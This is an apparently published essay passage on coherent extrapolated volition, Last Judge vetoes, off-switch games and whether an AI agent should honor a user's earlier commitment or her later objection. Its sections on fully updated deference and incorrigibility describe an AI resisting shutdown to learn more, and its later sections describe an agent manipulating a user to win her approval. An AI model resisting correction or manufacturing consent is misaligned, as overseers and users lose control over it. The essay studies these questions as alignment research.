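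An abhorrent verdict will often be at a medium distance, where the AI predicts that years of learning would lead people to accept it. It can't be at a short distance, because people still reject it after hearing the explanation. It needn't be at a long distance, because they understand what it would do and to whom.

### A strong "stop" and a weak "do this"

Yudkowsky thought that our distant idealized selves should have more power to prevent things than to require them. He wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that these selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the prediction is wrong, protecting some cheesecakes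 will have done very little harm.

The rule matters most when the verdict is to do something abhorrent. In one of the shocking futures Yudkowsky mentions, everyone is *uploaded*, so that their minds run on computers, whether they like it or not. Under his rule, the AI would need far more agreement and certainty to do this than to stop people from keeping chimpanzees in cages. That seems right, because people could recover from a mistaken ban on cages much more easily than from a mistaken upload.

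However, stopping something isn't always the more cautious choice. Yudkowsky suggests that future people might see sending children to school as a crime, and a ban on schools would change almost every childhood. An order to do something can also be rephrased as a ban. For example, an AI told to prevent all deaths from disease might decide that it had to upload everyone.

Yudkowsky then removed the rule from the initial design. While writing the essay, he realized that he had been treating CEV both as a first step and as a nice world to live in, and he decided that the rule belonged only to the nice world. He worried that the rule would trap humanity in its first program, because a big leap to a better one would require nearly everyone to agree. He said the rule might return if it didn't cause this problem. He also said he wouldn't object to a first step in which medium-distance wishes had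 to respect long-distance vetoes.

His worry is reasonable, but the change could remove the protection where people need it most, which is when the AI chooses its successor. A better program might later reverse a bad policy, but there might never be a better program if the AI chose a bad successor.

### Should the past have a veto?

The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act, and stop it if they were appalled. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Many would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to give up slavery. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if this was the result. He concludes that something about our own future is guaranteed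 to horrify us, however good that future is, because moral views will keep improving.

If he is right, both good and bad futures would horrify us, so we couldn't use our horror to tell them apart. Interracial marriage horrified many Americans in 1958, and their horror was likewise no evidence that it was wrong.

But the visitors from 1800 would also be right about some things. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900. By 2025, factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. A farmer from 1800 might recoil from both a shed full of caged hens and an interracial wedding. His reaction to the hens would be much better evidence that something had gone wrong, because he could see that the hens were suffering. Yudkowsky's example is a good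 argument against stopping the AI whenever an outcome horrifies us, but a much weaker one against looking at what the outcome would be.

### Deferring to a better mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls CEV an example of *indirect normativity*, in which designers give an AI an abstract description of the right values and let it work out what they are. He thinks we are too likely to make mistakes if we choose the values ourselves. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He also points to past moral errors, such as the burning of cats for entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. Even if we knew that only pleasure and pain mattered, we would still have to decide, for example, whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one.

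He also proposes a *principle of epistemic deference*. A superintelligence would probably have truer beliefs than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. This principle is compatible with letting people who know less than the AI veto an outcome, because CEV could produce a terrible outcome even if all the AI's beliefs were true. If the programmers described the idealization procedure badly, the AI might correctly work out what the procedure endorsed and then do something that no actual person would want after any amount of thought.

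Bostrom considers having an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, show people what the more powerful AI would do. This review might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make the project's sponsors less willing to let the AI follow humanity's idealized wishes instead of their own. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thinks this drawback is tiny compared with the destruction of the world. In *Superintelligence 25*, her notes for the group, she worries more that the review wouldn't work. If an AI has missed some subtle part of what people value, it may fail to identify the parts of the future they would object to, and so may not show them. She also thinks programmers might be able to review one AI before it takes over, but not trillions of AIs that are each smarter and faster than a human.

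### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's version of this check is a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. The judge could not edit the outcome, because that power would put them in a position to rule the world.

However, enough refusals would let the programmers steer the outcome. If they can try three designs and keep the one they like best, they have log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. With sixteen designs, they have 4 bits. Yudkowsky would allow three attempts and thinks anyone who needs more is incompetent.

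Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, illustrates the problem by imagining ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they look at the outcome, they may be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a fault in the program that turns their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to let a single volunteer look at the outcome and accept or reject it. The volunteer might sit in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the rejected future.

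It would be hard to choose the right judge to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which babies grow into strange, highly intelligent beings instead of human adults. The judge would see the weeping parents and read wise-sounding philosophical arguments for letting it happen. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten such dilemmas, he wouldn't get all ten right. A judge open-minded enough to accept interracial marriage in 1800 might also accept what happened to the babies. Whoever appointed the judge could also try to get the answer they wanted. Yudkowsky gives the example of terrorists who build an AI and might be tempted to interfere if they found out that everyone would end up an atheist.

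A single bit is also a blunt veto, because the judge has to accept or reject the whole future, while the woman can accept one verdict and refuse another. Suppose a good future has 1,000 unfamiliar features, and the judge has a 99.9 percent chance of tolerating each one. If these reactions are independent and one intolerable feature is enough for a refusal, the judge has only about a 37 percent chance of approving that future. To avoid rejecting most good futures, the judge would have to ignore some reactions of horror, and one of those might be a sign that something is really wrong.

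### A judge who approves

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg considers giving an AI's off switch to a judge, an idealized version of a person. He argues that people would still urgently need to work out what the AI should aim for. The switch might fail, or a reckless team might remove it because they were sure that their goal was right. A careful team might also disable it after it stopped the AI several times, because they reasonably thought it was broken and feared that a rival would launch something worse.

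The switch might also work perfectly and still not help. Suppose the programmers try to idealize a man named Steve, but because of a false assumption about human minds, the result isn't quite human. This being knows that the AI's goal is bad. It also knows that it isn't human, and it is so uncomfortable about interfering with human plans that it approves the launch. Steve would never have reasoned this way, but he doesn't understand the problem with the AI's goal, so he doesn't object.

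The programmers could require the idealized Steve to approve of the procedure that produced him. Cederborg argues that this might make things worse. Suppose one possible idealization of Steve is Dave, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement favors people like Dave. If Steve hates that kind of self-regard, every reasonable idealization of him might reject a procedure that favors it, and so fail the requirement. Dave would pass, so he could end up representing Steve because Steve can't stand people like him. This is self-ratification again, and here it would determine who gets the off switch.

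These examples are contrived, and those about idealized judges don't apply if the judge is an ordinary person. Steve might also recoil from a preview of a world run by fanatics even if he didn't know why the program had chosen it. So here too it helps to have someone who hasn't been through the procedure check the result, though the procedure can still affect what they see, as Grace's objection suggests. Cederborg doesn't object to having a judge, which he compares to a seatbelt that is useful unless the driver comes to believe, because of it, that crashes are harmless.

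### When the majority or the rules are the problem

Arbital advises against using CEV for the first powerful AI anyone builds. It recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task and saving CEV for later, when people are confident they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

Arbital also considers what to do if most people's idealized wishes are abhorrent, for example if 90 percent of idealized humanity would like a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. It suggests letting the idealized selves of everyone who contributed to the project vote yes or no on the result. If they voted no, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had the power to do so. If they also rejected the new result, the AI would shut down. The vote gives revulsion a formal role, but it counts only the revulsion of people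 who have already been idealized. In 2004, Yudkowsky refused to protect even basic rights in the initial program, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

A harmless-looking voting rule can cause trouble too. Under one version of Bostrom's parliament of idealized selves, if the members can't agree, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99 percent, failing to agree would be worth

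0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

on average, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 percent could therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with this objection and agrees that nobody should use the random-dictator rule. He adds that anyone who might not notice the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

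### Beings who don't get a say

CEV idealizes only humans who are alive when it runs. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret compares this to idealizing only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. With enough reflection, the men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but nobody should accept the risk that they wouldn't. Moret thinks that animals and possible digital minds face a greater risk, since humans already make enormous numbers of animals suffer for the taste of meat. An AI that followed human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets or run huge numbers of simulations in which digital minds suffered. He proposes idealizing all sentient beings instead, though he accepts that other considerations could outweigh his reasons.

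Arbital responds to proposals like this by arguing that CEV will protect animals anyway if people would care about them after reflection. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small minority who felt strongly should be able to prevent it. Arbital also warns that idealized animals might want things that would make us regret giving them a vote. These are good reasons to hope that CEV would treat animals well, but animals would be harmed if that hope were mistaken.

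Moret's objection also makes the Last Judge less reassuring. If humans care too little about other minds even after idealization, a human judge probably will too. The suffering might also happen inside a computer, where the judge wouldn't notice it. CEV and the judge would then share a blind spot, as the woman and her simulated self might.

### Will reflection lead to agreement?

CEV can do much only if people's idealized wishes agree. Sobel's objections make it doubtful that even one person's idealized selves would agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humanity's would, because people would start from different moral views and trust different ways of reflecting. They expect superintelligent AI to help people correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning, and perhaps to let each person run billions of simulated reflections. But even people who start with the same views could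 end up far apart after that much reflection.

People today agree that health and wealth are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these help with almost any goal. With far more advanced technology, someone who values only pleasure might want to live in undifferentiated bliss, which would look awful to someone who wants to have and fulfill ambitions. People also agree partly because of social pressure. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the church should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress isn't a strong reason for optimism either. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organizing, which chickens can't do, and people might design digital minds never to complain.

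If they are right, CEV would probably produce fewer abhorrent verdicts, because it wouldn't act where large groups still strongly disagreed after reflection. But it would do less good. In Bostrom's analogy, people with different favorite dishes can still agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI might prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that groups with different values are more likely to reach a very good future by trading than by coming to agree. They add that threats could ruin such trades, as with the people who want to create hell.

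People may also reject a future that contains nothing cruel. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem to lack what we care about, even if it involved a lot of moral reflection and nothing offensive by human standards. Others think a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today. More reflection might not settle this disagreement.

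### Alternatives to extrapolation

Some recent proposals would restrict idealized wishes or stop relying on them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose an AI that aims to be competent, but only within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If idealized humanity approved of lying to people for their own good, an AI following CEV might exaggerate how well a medicine worked so that patients would take it. Kazeev and Phan would let their AI choose what to emphasize, as an honest doctor might, but not make anything up. They argue that honesty and predictable laws help people achieve almost any goal. They also say that researchers can already test an AI for accuracy and honesty, whereas nobody can check what CEV would recommend.

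These limits would still allow many abhorrent verdicts. An AI could move the woman's brother to the public ward without lying or breaking any laws. It is also unclear why honesty should be an absolute limit if it matters because it is usually useful, since idealized humanity might know of a case where it isn't. Perhaps the best answer is that the AI could be mistaken about what idealized humanity would want. People who recoil from its plan can try to stop it if the AI is honest, but they may never learn of the plan if it deceives them.

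Kazeev and Phan also discuss a 2025 proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which everyone with a stake in an AI's behavior would negotiate the standards it should follow. This would let actual people object to a standard they found abhorrent. But Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiators with bad values might agree on bad standards.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, but they don't assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge on a coherent endpoint. They would let individuals and communities decide what their AI systems should aim for, and have many institutions, rather than one, oversee those systems. A person could authorize an AI to hold her to her long-term goals, but nobody else should define those goals. She wouldn't have to adopt an idealized self's verdict if she found it abhorrent.

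Letting a community choose an AI's goals would protect people from an AI that claimed to know what was good for them, but would also make it harder for an AI to correct a community that was confidently wrong. A slaveholding community in 1850 would have chosen goals compatible with slavery. Laukkonen and colleagues reject the idea that every preference deserves to be satisfied, and they want AI systems to remain safe and cooperative. But the people that community enslaved would have needed an outside institution that could overrule the community's choice.

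## Should an AI honor the commitment or keep checking with the person?

A personal AI agent, which acts for one user through that user's accounts, can face the same conflict on a small scale when the user anticipates a later request or objection and tells the agent to ignore it. At noon, a man who keeps losing money at online poker tells his agent, "Refuse if I ask to gamble tonight." At eleven that night, he asks for a game. The woman with the simulation tells her agent, "Carry out what my simulated reflection concludes, even if I object." A few weeks later, she reads that the agent is about to move her brother to the public ward, and she tells it to stop.

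### What separates the two requests

The agent probably shouldn't let the man play poker that evening. At noon he pictured an evening without poker and wanted it, so he has endorsed the outcome himself. The agent only has to predict that he will still prefer that outcome at breakfast, and it may have records of a dozen mornings when he did. If the prediction is wrong, he has lost one evening's fun but can play on Thursday, and nobody else is worse off.

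The woman has never endorsed moving her brother. She didn't know about the plan when she signed, and she rejects it now. Only her simulated self endorses it, after living through several years that she hasn't. If the move goes badly, the agent may not be able to undo it, and her brother would suffer most.

The man also asked his agent only to withhold help. If it refuses to open the poker site, he can still open it on his phone. The woman asked hers to act, and once it has signed the transfer papers, she may no longer have a choice. Refusing to help a user is much easier to defend than using their money and signature against their wishes.

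Many requests fall in between. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Like the man, Alice chose the outcome herself, but she set no end date. By the time she changes her mind, she may have recovered or decided she would rather enjoy her meals. If she asks while her neighbors are eating pizza, the assistant could reasonably make her wait until morning. If she still wants to drop the rule after a calm week, it has little reason to keep refusing.

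### The off-switch game

The formal case for checking comes from research on whether an AI would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain how much the action would benefit her.

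Suppose a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow the action or switch it off. Let U be the action's value to her, and let switching off be worth 0. If she judges perfectly, she allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is at least as high as the value of acting at once or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is better than both.

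For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If she errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 40 percent, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to act without asking.

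When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should ask only if the person would be wrong less often than it would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 95 percent confident should therefore ask only people who err less than 5 percent of the time. In the earlier example, the woman recoils from 10 percent of acceptable outcomes and fails to recoil from 10 percent of unacceptable ones. If her agent were 95 percent confident in a verdict, acting would be worth 9 and asking her only 8.5. But if the loss from a bad outcome were 50 instead of 10, acting would be worth 7 and asking 8.3. The agent should then ask, for the same reason that she did better to keep her veto.

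Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an AI should always defer. They say it would be irresponsible to give an unaccompanied toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking her to preschool. They also prove that if a robot is certain what a person wants, deferring to her is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes their result, a robot that is very unsure what she wants will want to ask her but will be too inefficient to be useful.

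The kind of mistake people make matters, as well as how often they make it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, such as when choosing a sandwich rather than a surgeon. The company could argue that the woman is instead reliable about small things but unreliable about any verdict far from what she now values. If so, her low average error rate would understate how often she is wrong about such verdicts. But a simulation might also be least reliable about verdicts far from anything its designers could check.

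### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. She knows which version she has, the assistant knows which version the code is for, and neither can tell the other. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

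| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes if she has version 2.0 and no otherwise. Their average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code and asks only about the newer code, their average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So they do best when the assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

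Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss. The company could use this result to argue that the actual woman has nothing to add, because her simulated self started with all her memories and then studied for several years.

She could add whatever she has learned since the simulation copied her. For example, she may have visited the ward or noticed that her brother has made a friend at his nursing home. The proof also assumes that both sides agree on which outcomes are good, but the simulation may have changed what the simulated woman values.

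If the agent could tell the woman everything it knew, she could decide alone with no loss. Garber and colleagues also show that a partial explanation can make the best joint policy less deferential, though it can't lower that policy's value. An agent that can send her only a two-page summary might therefore do best by asking her less often than one that can't explain anything.

### An AI with nothing left to learn

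In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her choice, which they acknowledge is an important limitation. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. A personal agent has many other sources, which may include years of its user's messages and bank records. The woman's agent also has the results of a hundred simulations.

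This limitation is the basis of an objection called *fully updated deference*, which MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, raised against this approach to AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but has badly misunderstood them. It thinks people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, but doesn't know which color that is. If people try to shut it down, it could let them, since they would probably make more things in the right color than it would by guessing. But it could do better by resisting, finding out that they like red, and making red paperclips.

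The AI defers only because people's reactions give it information. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no reason to keep asking, even if its conclusion is wrong. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to resist being shut down before then.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that an AI should never be certain of something so wrong. That could happen only if its designers had given the truth zero probability from the start. An AI that began with a wide range of possibilities would converge on what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission along the way. He added that even if its final model were slightly off, people might get 99.9 percent of the benefit of a perfect one, which is probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

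Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop asking once it expects that no further evidence is worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He also thought that any learning rule anyone knows how to write down would converge on something far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) supports Yudkowsky's side by describing cases in which an AI that learns people's values ignores a shutdown command because its designers gave it a faulty model of what those values could be.

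Russell's reply seems right when the AI is missing a fact. If the woman's agent doesn't know whether she would mind a ward without a garden, more evidence will help. But it can't tell from her messages whether a brother's special claim on her is a bias to correct or something she rightly cares about. The agent's designers have to build in some assumption about that, and if it is wrong, more messages won't fix it.

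The objection also shows that asking for information is different from asking for permission. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation learns nothing new from the answer, but she still has to ask because it is the patient's body. In the off-switch game, the person's refusal matters only as evidence. But if the woman has a right to refuse the drug, her agent should stop when she says no, even if it predicted her answer a month ago.

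Some researchers have tried to build this kind of deference into an AI directly, by making it *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result holds only if the AI is already trying to do what a human wants, and getting an AI to do that is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a small set of built-in goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. If such methods work outside these models, an agent could be sure of the woman's wishes and still stop when told to.

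### Whose approval counts?

An AI that always checked with the person would still have a problem, because it could influence the person's answer. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant whose developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfied them more than nagging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice, and she ends up eating badly. She is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

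To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues use a model in which a person's way of evaluating things can change, and the AI's actions can change it. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he believes them, he rates it at +100. Whether the AI should show them depends on which Bob does the rating:

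- **Initial preferences:** The AI judges everything by what Bob wanted at the start. If he starts out as himself, it leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way, and if he somehow comes to his senses, it will draw him back in.
- **Current preferences:** The AI judges each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so converting him pays off by the third.
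- **Final preferences:** The AI judges everything by what Bob wants at the end. Converting him then pays off immediately, because the Bob who objected never gets to rate anything.

Similarly, holding the woman to her contract gives authority to her initial preferences, while asking her each time gives it to her current ones. When the company tells her she will be grateful in a year, it appeals to her final preferences.

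An AI that serves only a person's initial preferences has no direct reason to change him, but it may still have an indirect one. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but becoming one would make him hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it even after he wants to quit.

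Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find serious faults in all of them. One rule, which they say includes CEV, treats a single set of preferences as correct. This works if the designers choose well, but someone has to choose, and the AI might still push people away from those preferences, as it did with Derek. Another rule judges the AI by the preferences the person would have had without it, but this rules out the AI helping her improve them.

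The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person the AI could bring about would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This would keep the woman's brother where he is, because the actual woman objects. But it would also stop the AI from talking Bob out of his conspiracy theories, since the Bob who believes them would object. In several of the paper's examples, the rule forbids the AI from doing anything.

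They don't think these problems make a helpful AI impossible. People often help friends whose preferences are changing, without a theory of which preferences count. But an AI may be rewarded according to how satisfied people say they are, and a friend usually isn't.

### How well AI can persuade and predict

All of this matters mainly because AI can change people's minds. In experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker found that nearly all of a sample of the model's claims were true. This is encouraging, because the model persuaded people with evidence. It also suggests that a short conversation with an AI can change convictions people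 have held for years, and the models available in late 2026 are much more capable.

An AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite an experiment in which Facebook changed what appeared in 689,003 users' feeds and found that the emotions in their own posts changed too. The effect was tiny, but the users didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't guard against it. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

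AI can also predict a lot about what people will say. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it predict each person's answers to a standard social survey. The model was 85 percent as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later.

This is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model could predict what the woman would think after years of reflection. Park could check the predictions because his participants answered the survey. Nobody can check the simulated woman's conclusions, because the actual woman will never live through those years. Researchers could at least test shorter predictions by asking a model what 500 people will think about a question after a weekend of reading and discussion, then holding the event and comparing their answers. Even if the model did well, the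 woman would have to trust that its accuracy held up over several years, and some of the changes it predicted might be mistakes that a weekend of discussion tends to produce.

### Can rules stop an AI from manufacturing approval?

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should limit how it does so. They propose several constraints on an AI that tries to improve someone's well-being. The one closest to the woman's contract is *reflective endorsement*:

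D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and D is how dissatisfied she would be with τ, judged by θ_T. D is high if she would rather have had another course that was readily available. The AI may not let D exceed a tolerance ε, which somebody has to choose.

This rule doesn't prevent self-ratification. The old clown's father broke his legs, but the clown blessed him for it, so the clown's D was low. An AI could satisfy the rule by giving the woman a good outcome or by changing her until she liked a bad one. The other constraints may or may not rule out the second method.

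One of them, *inner coherence*, limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values. It would stop an AI from exploiting the man's urge to gamble when he also wants to save money. But it may not protect the woman, because an AI can also reduce conflict by removing a commitment. If she stopped caring about her brother, she would no longer be torn between him and the strangers.

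Under *epistemic integrity*, the AI may not make the factual beliefs that shape her preferences less accurate. This should rule out lying to her about the ward. But the AI could still tell her true things about the strangers, one family at a time, until she stopped thinking about her brother. Kanwal and Tran also say that the constraint doesn't cover moral disagreement, and she and her simulated self disagree mainly about morality.

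*Bounded influence* does the most to stop an AI from changing a person's preferences to win her approval. It compares her expected preferences under the AI's plan with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal interference, and caps both the difference at each moment and the total difference over time. Kanwal and Tran describe the first cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline. This is an advantage because the cap would also constrain an agent that changed her mind gradually.

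The formula can also miss influence because it compares average preferences. If an AI were equally likely to make her much more or much less devoted to her brother, the formula might register no influence at all. The caps would also block a good argument as readily as a manipulative one if both changed her mind by the same amount. An AI held to them could barely influence a slaveholder, so he would remain one. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

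Their last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires an AI to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want. This favors a trial month on the ward over a permanent move. But the constraint weakens as the AI becomes more confident, so an AI that was confidently wrong about what the woman wanted would have little reason to keep her options open.

Together, these constraints would make it harder, but not impossible, for an AI to produce the approval by which it is judged. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the tolerances or how to measure preferences. If the company chooses these, it can choose them so that its own agent passes.

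AI developers have begun to publish rules for their models. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior the company intends for the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar framework for how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. Outsiders can use these documents to compare an agent's conduct with what its developer intended. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document. Before the woman authorizes an agent, she should find out which rules apply to it, what they require when a new instruction contradicts an old one, and whether anyone has tested that it complies.

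### The case for honoring the commitment

Sometimes people need an agent that won't give in. If the man could get his game by asking twice, his noon request would be useless. An older woman who worries about fraud might tell her agent to wait a day before sending more than $1,000 to anyone new, even if she insists. If a caller pretending to be her grandson frightens her into insisting, she needs the agent to wait anyway.

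An agent that can act on the woman's signature without asking her again also has less reason to manipulate her. If it must get her approval before it moves her brother, and its developers trained it to complete tasks, it has an incentive to ask when she is tired, leave out the photograph of the ward, or keep asking every evening. This is perhaps the best argument for honoring her contract, because it applies even if her judgment is excellent.

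But her signature is also a form of approval, and an agent could have influenced it, for example by spending the previous year telling her how wise her simulated self would be. Honoring the contract gives the agent a reason to manipulate her once, before she signs, when she least understands what she is agreeing to.

The strangers her money could save also have a stake in whether the agent holds her to her commitment. But she can already refuse to give them her money, and most people don't think a bank should override that refusal, even if the bank is right about what she ought to do. An agent that took her money against her will would need more justification than its confidence in the verdict.

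### The case for checking

The woman is the first person outside the simulation with both a reason to look for a mistake and the power to stop it. If the agent ignores her, other people might not look for a mistake until her brother is on the ward.

Scale is another reason to let people refuse. A human trustee who misjudges what the woman would want harms one family, but millions of people may use the same AI agent, and a flaw in how it simulates reflection could produce the same mistake for many of them. If they can refuse, a sudden rise in refusals may alert the company to a flaw that it might otherwise discover only from the damage.

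Checking works badly if the agent seeking a particular answer also controls how the question is asked. Like the Last Judge, the woman can respond only to what the AI shows her. A different system, which gains nothing if she agrees, could explain the verdict to her. It could present the arguments for and against the plan side by side, ask her once, and give her sister the same pages. The company could also compare how often people agree under different wordings. If 80 percent of people agree after reading a cheerful summary but only 40 percent agree after reading a plain one, agreement after the cheerful summary isn't good evidence that people have accepted the reasons.

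So the agent should usually refuse to help the man gamble that night and stop when the woman tells it to. A person's later objection should matter most when she never chose the outcome herself, the agent would have to act against her, and it couldn't undo the result. The agent can much more easily justify keeping a commitment over her objection if she understood it, it ends soon, and it only requires the agent to withhold help.

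Other people's claims complicate this. Suppose the woman had promised the nursing home a year's fees and told her agent to pay them even if she later told it not to. If she tries to cancel in March, she can release the agent from its promise to her, but the home, which may have turned another patient away, can still hold her to her own promise, as it could if she had no agent. Her consent also wouldn't be enough to move her brother. If she read the verdict, thought about it for a month and said yes, the agent should still ask whether he can understand the plan, what he wants, and who is responsible for protecting his interests if hers have changed.
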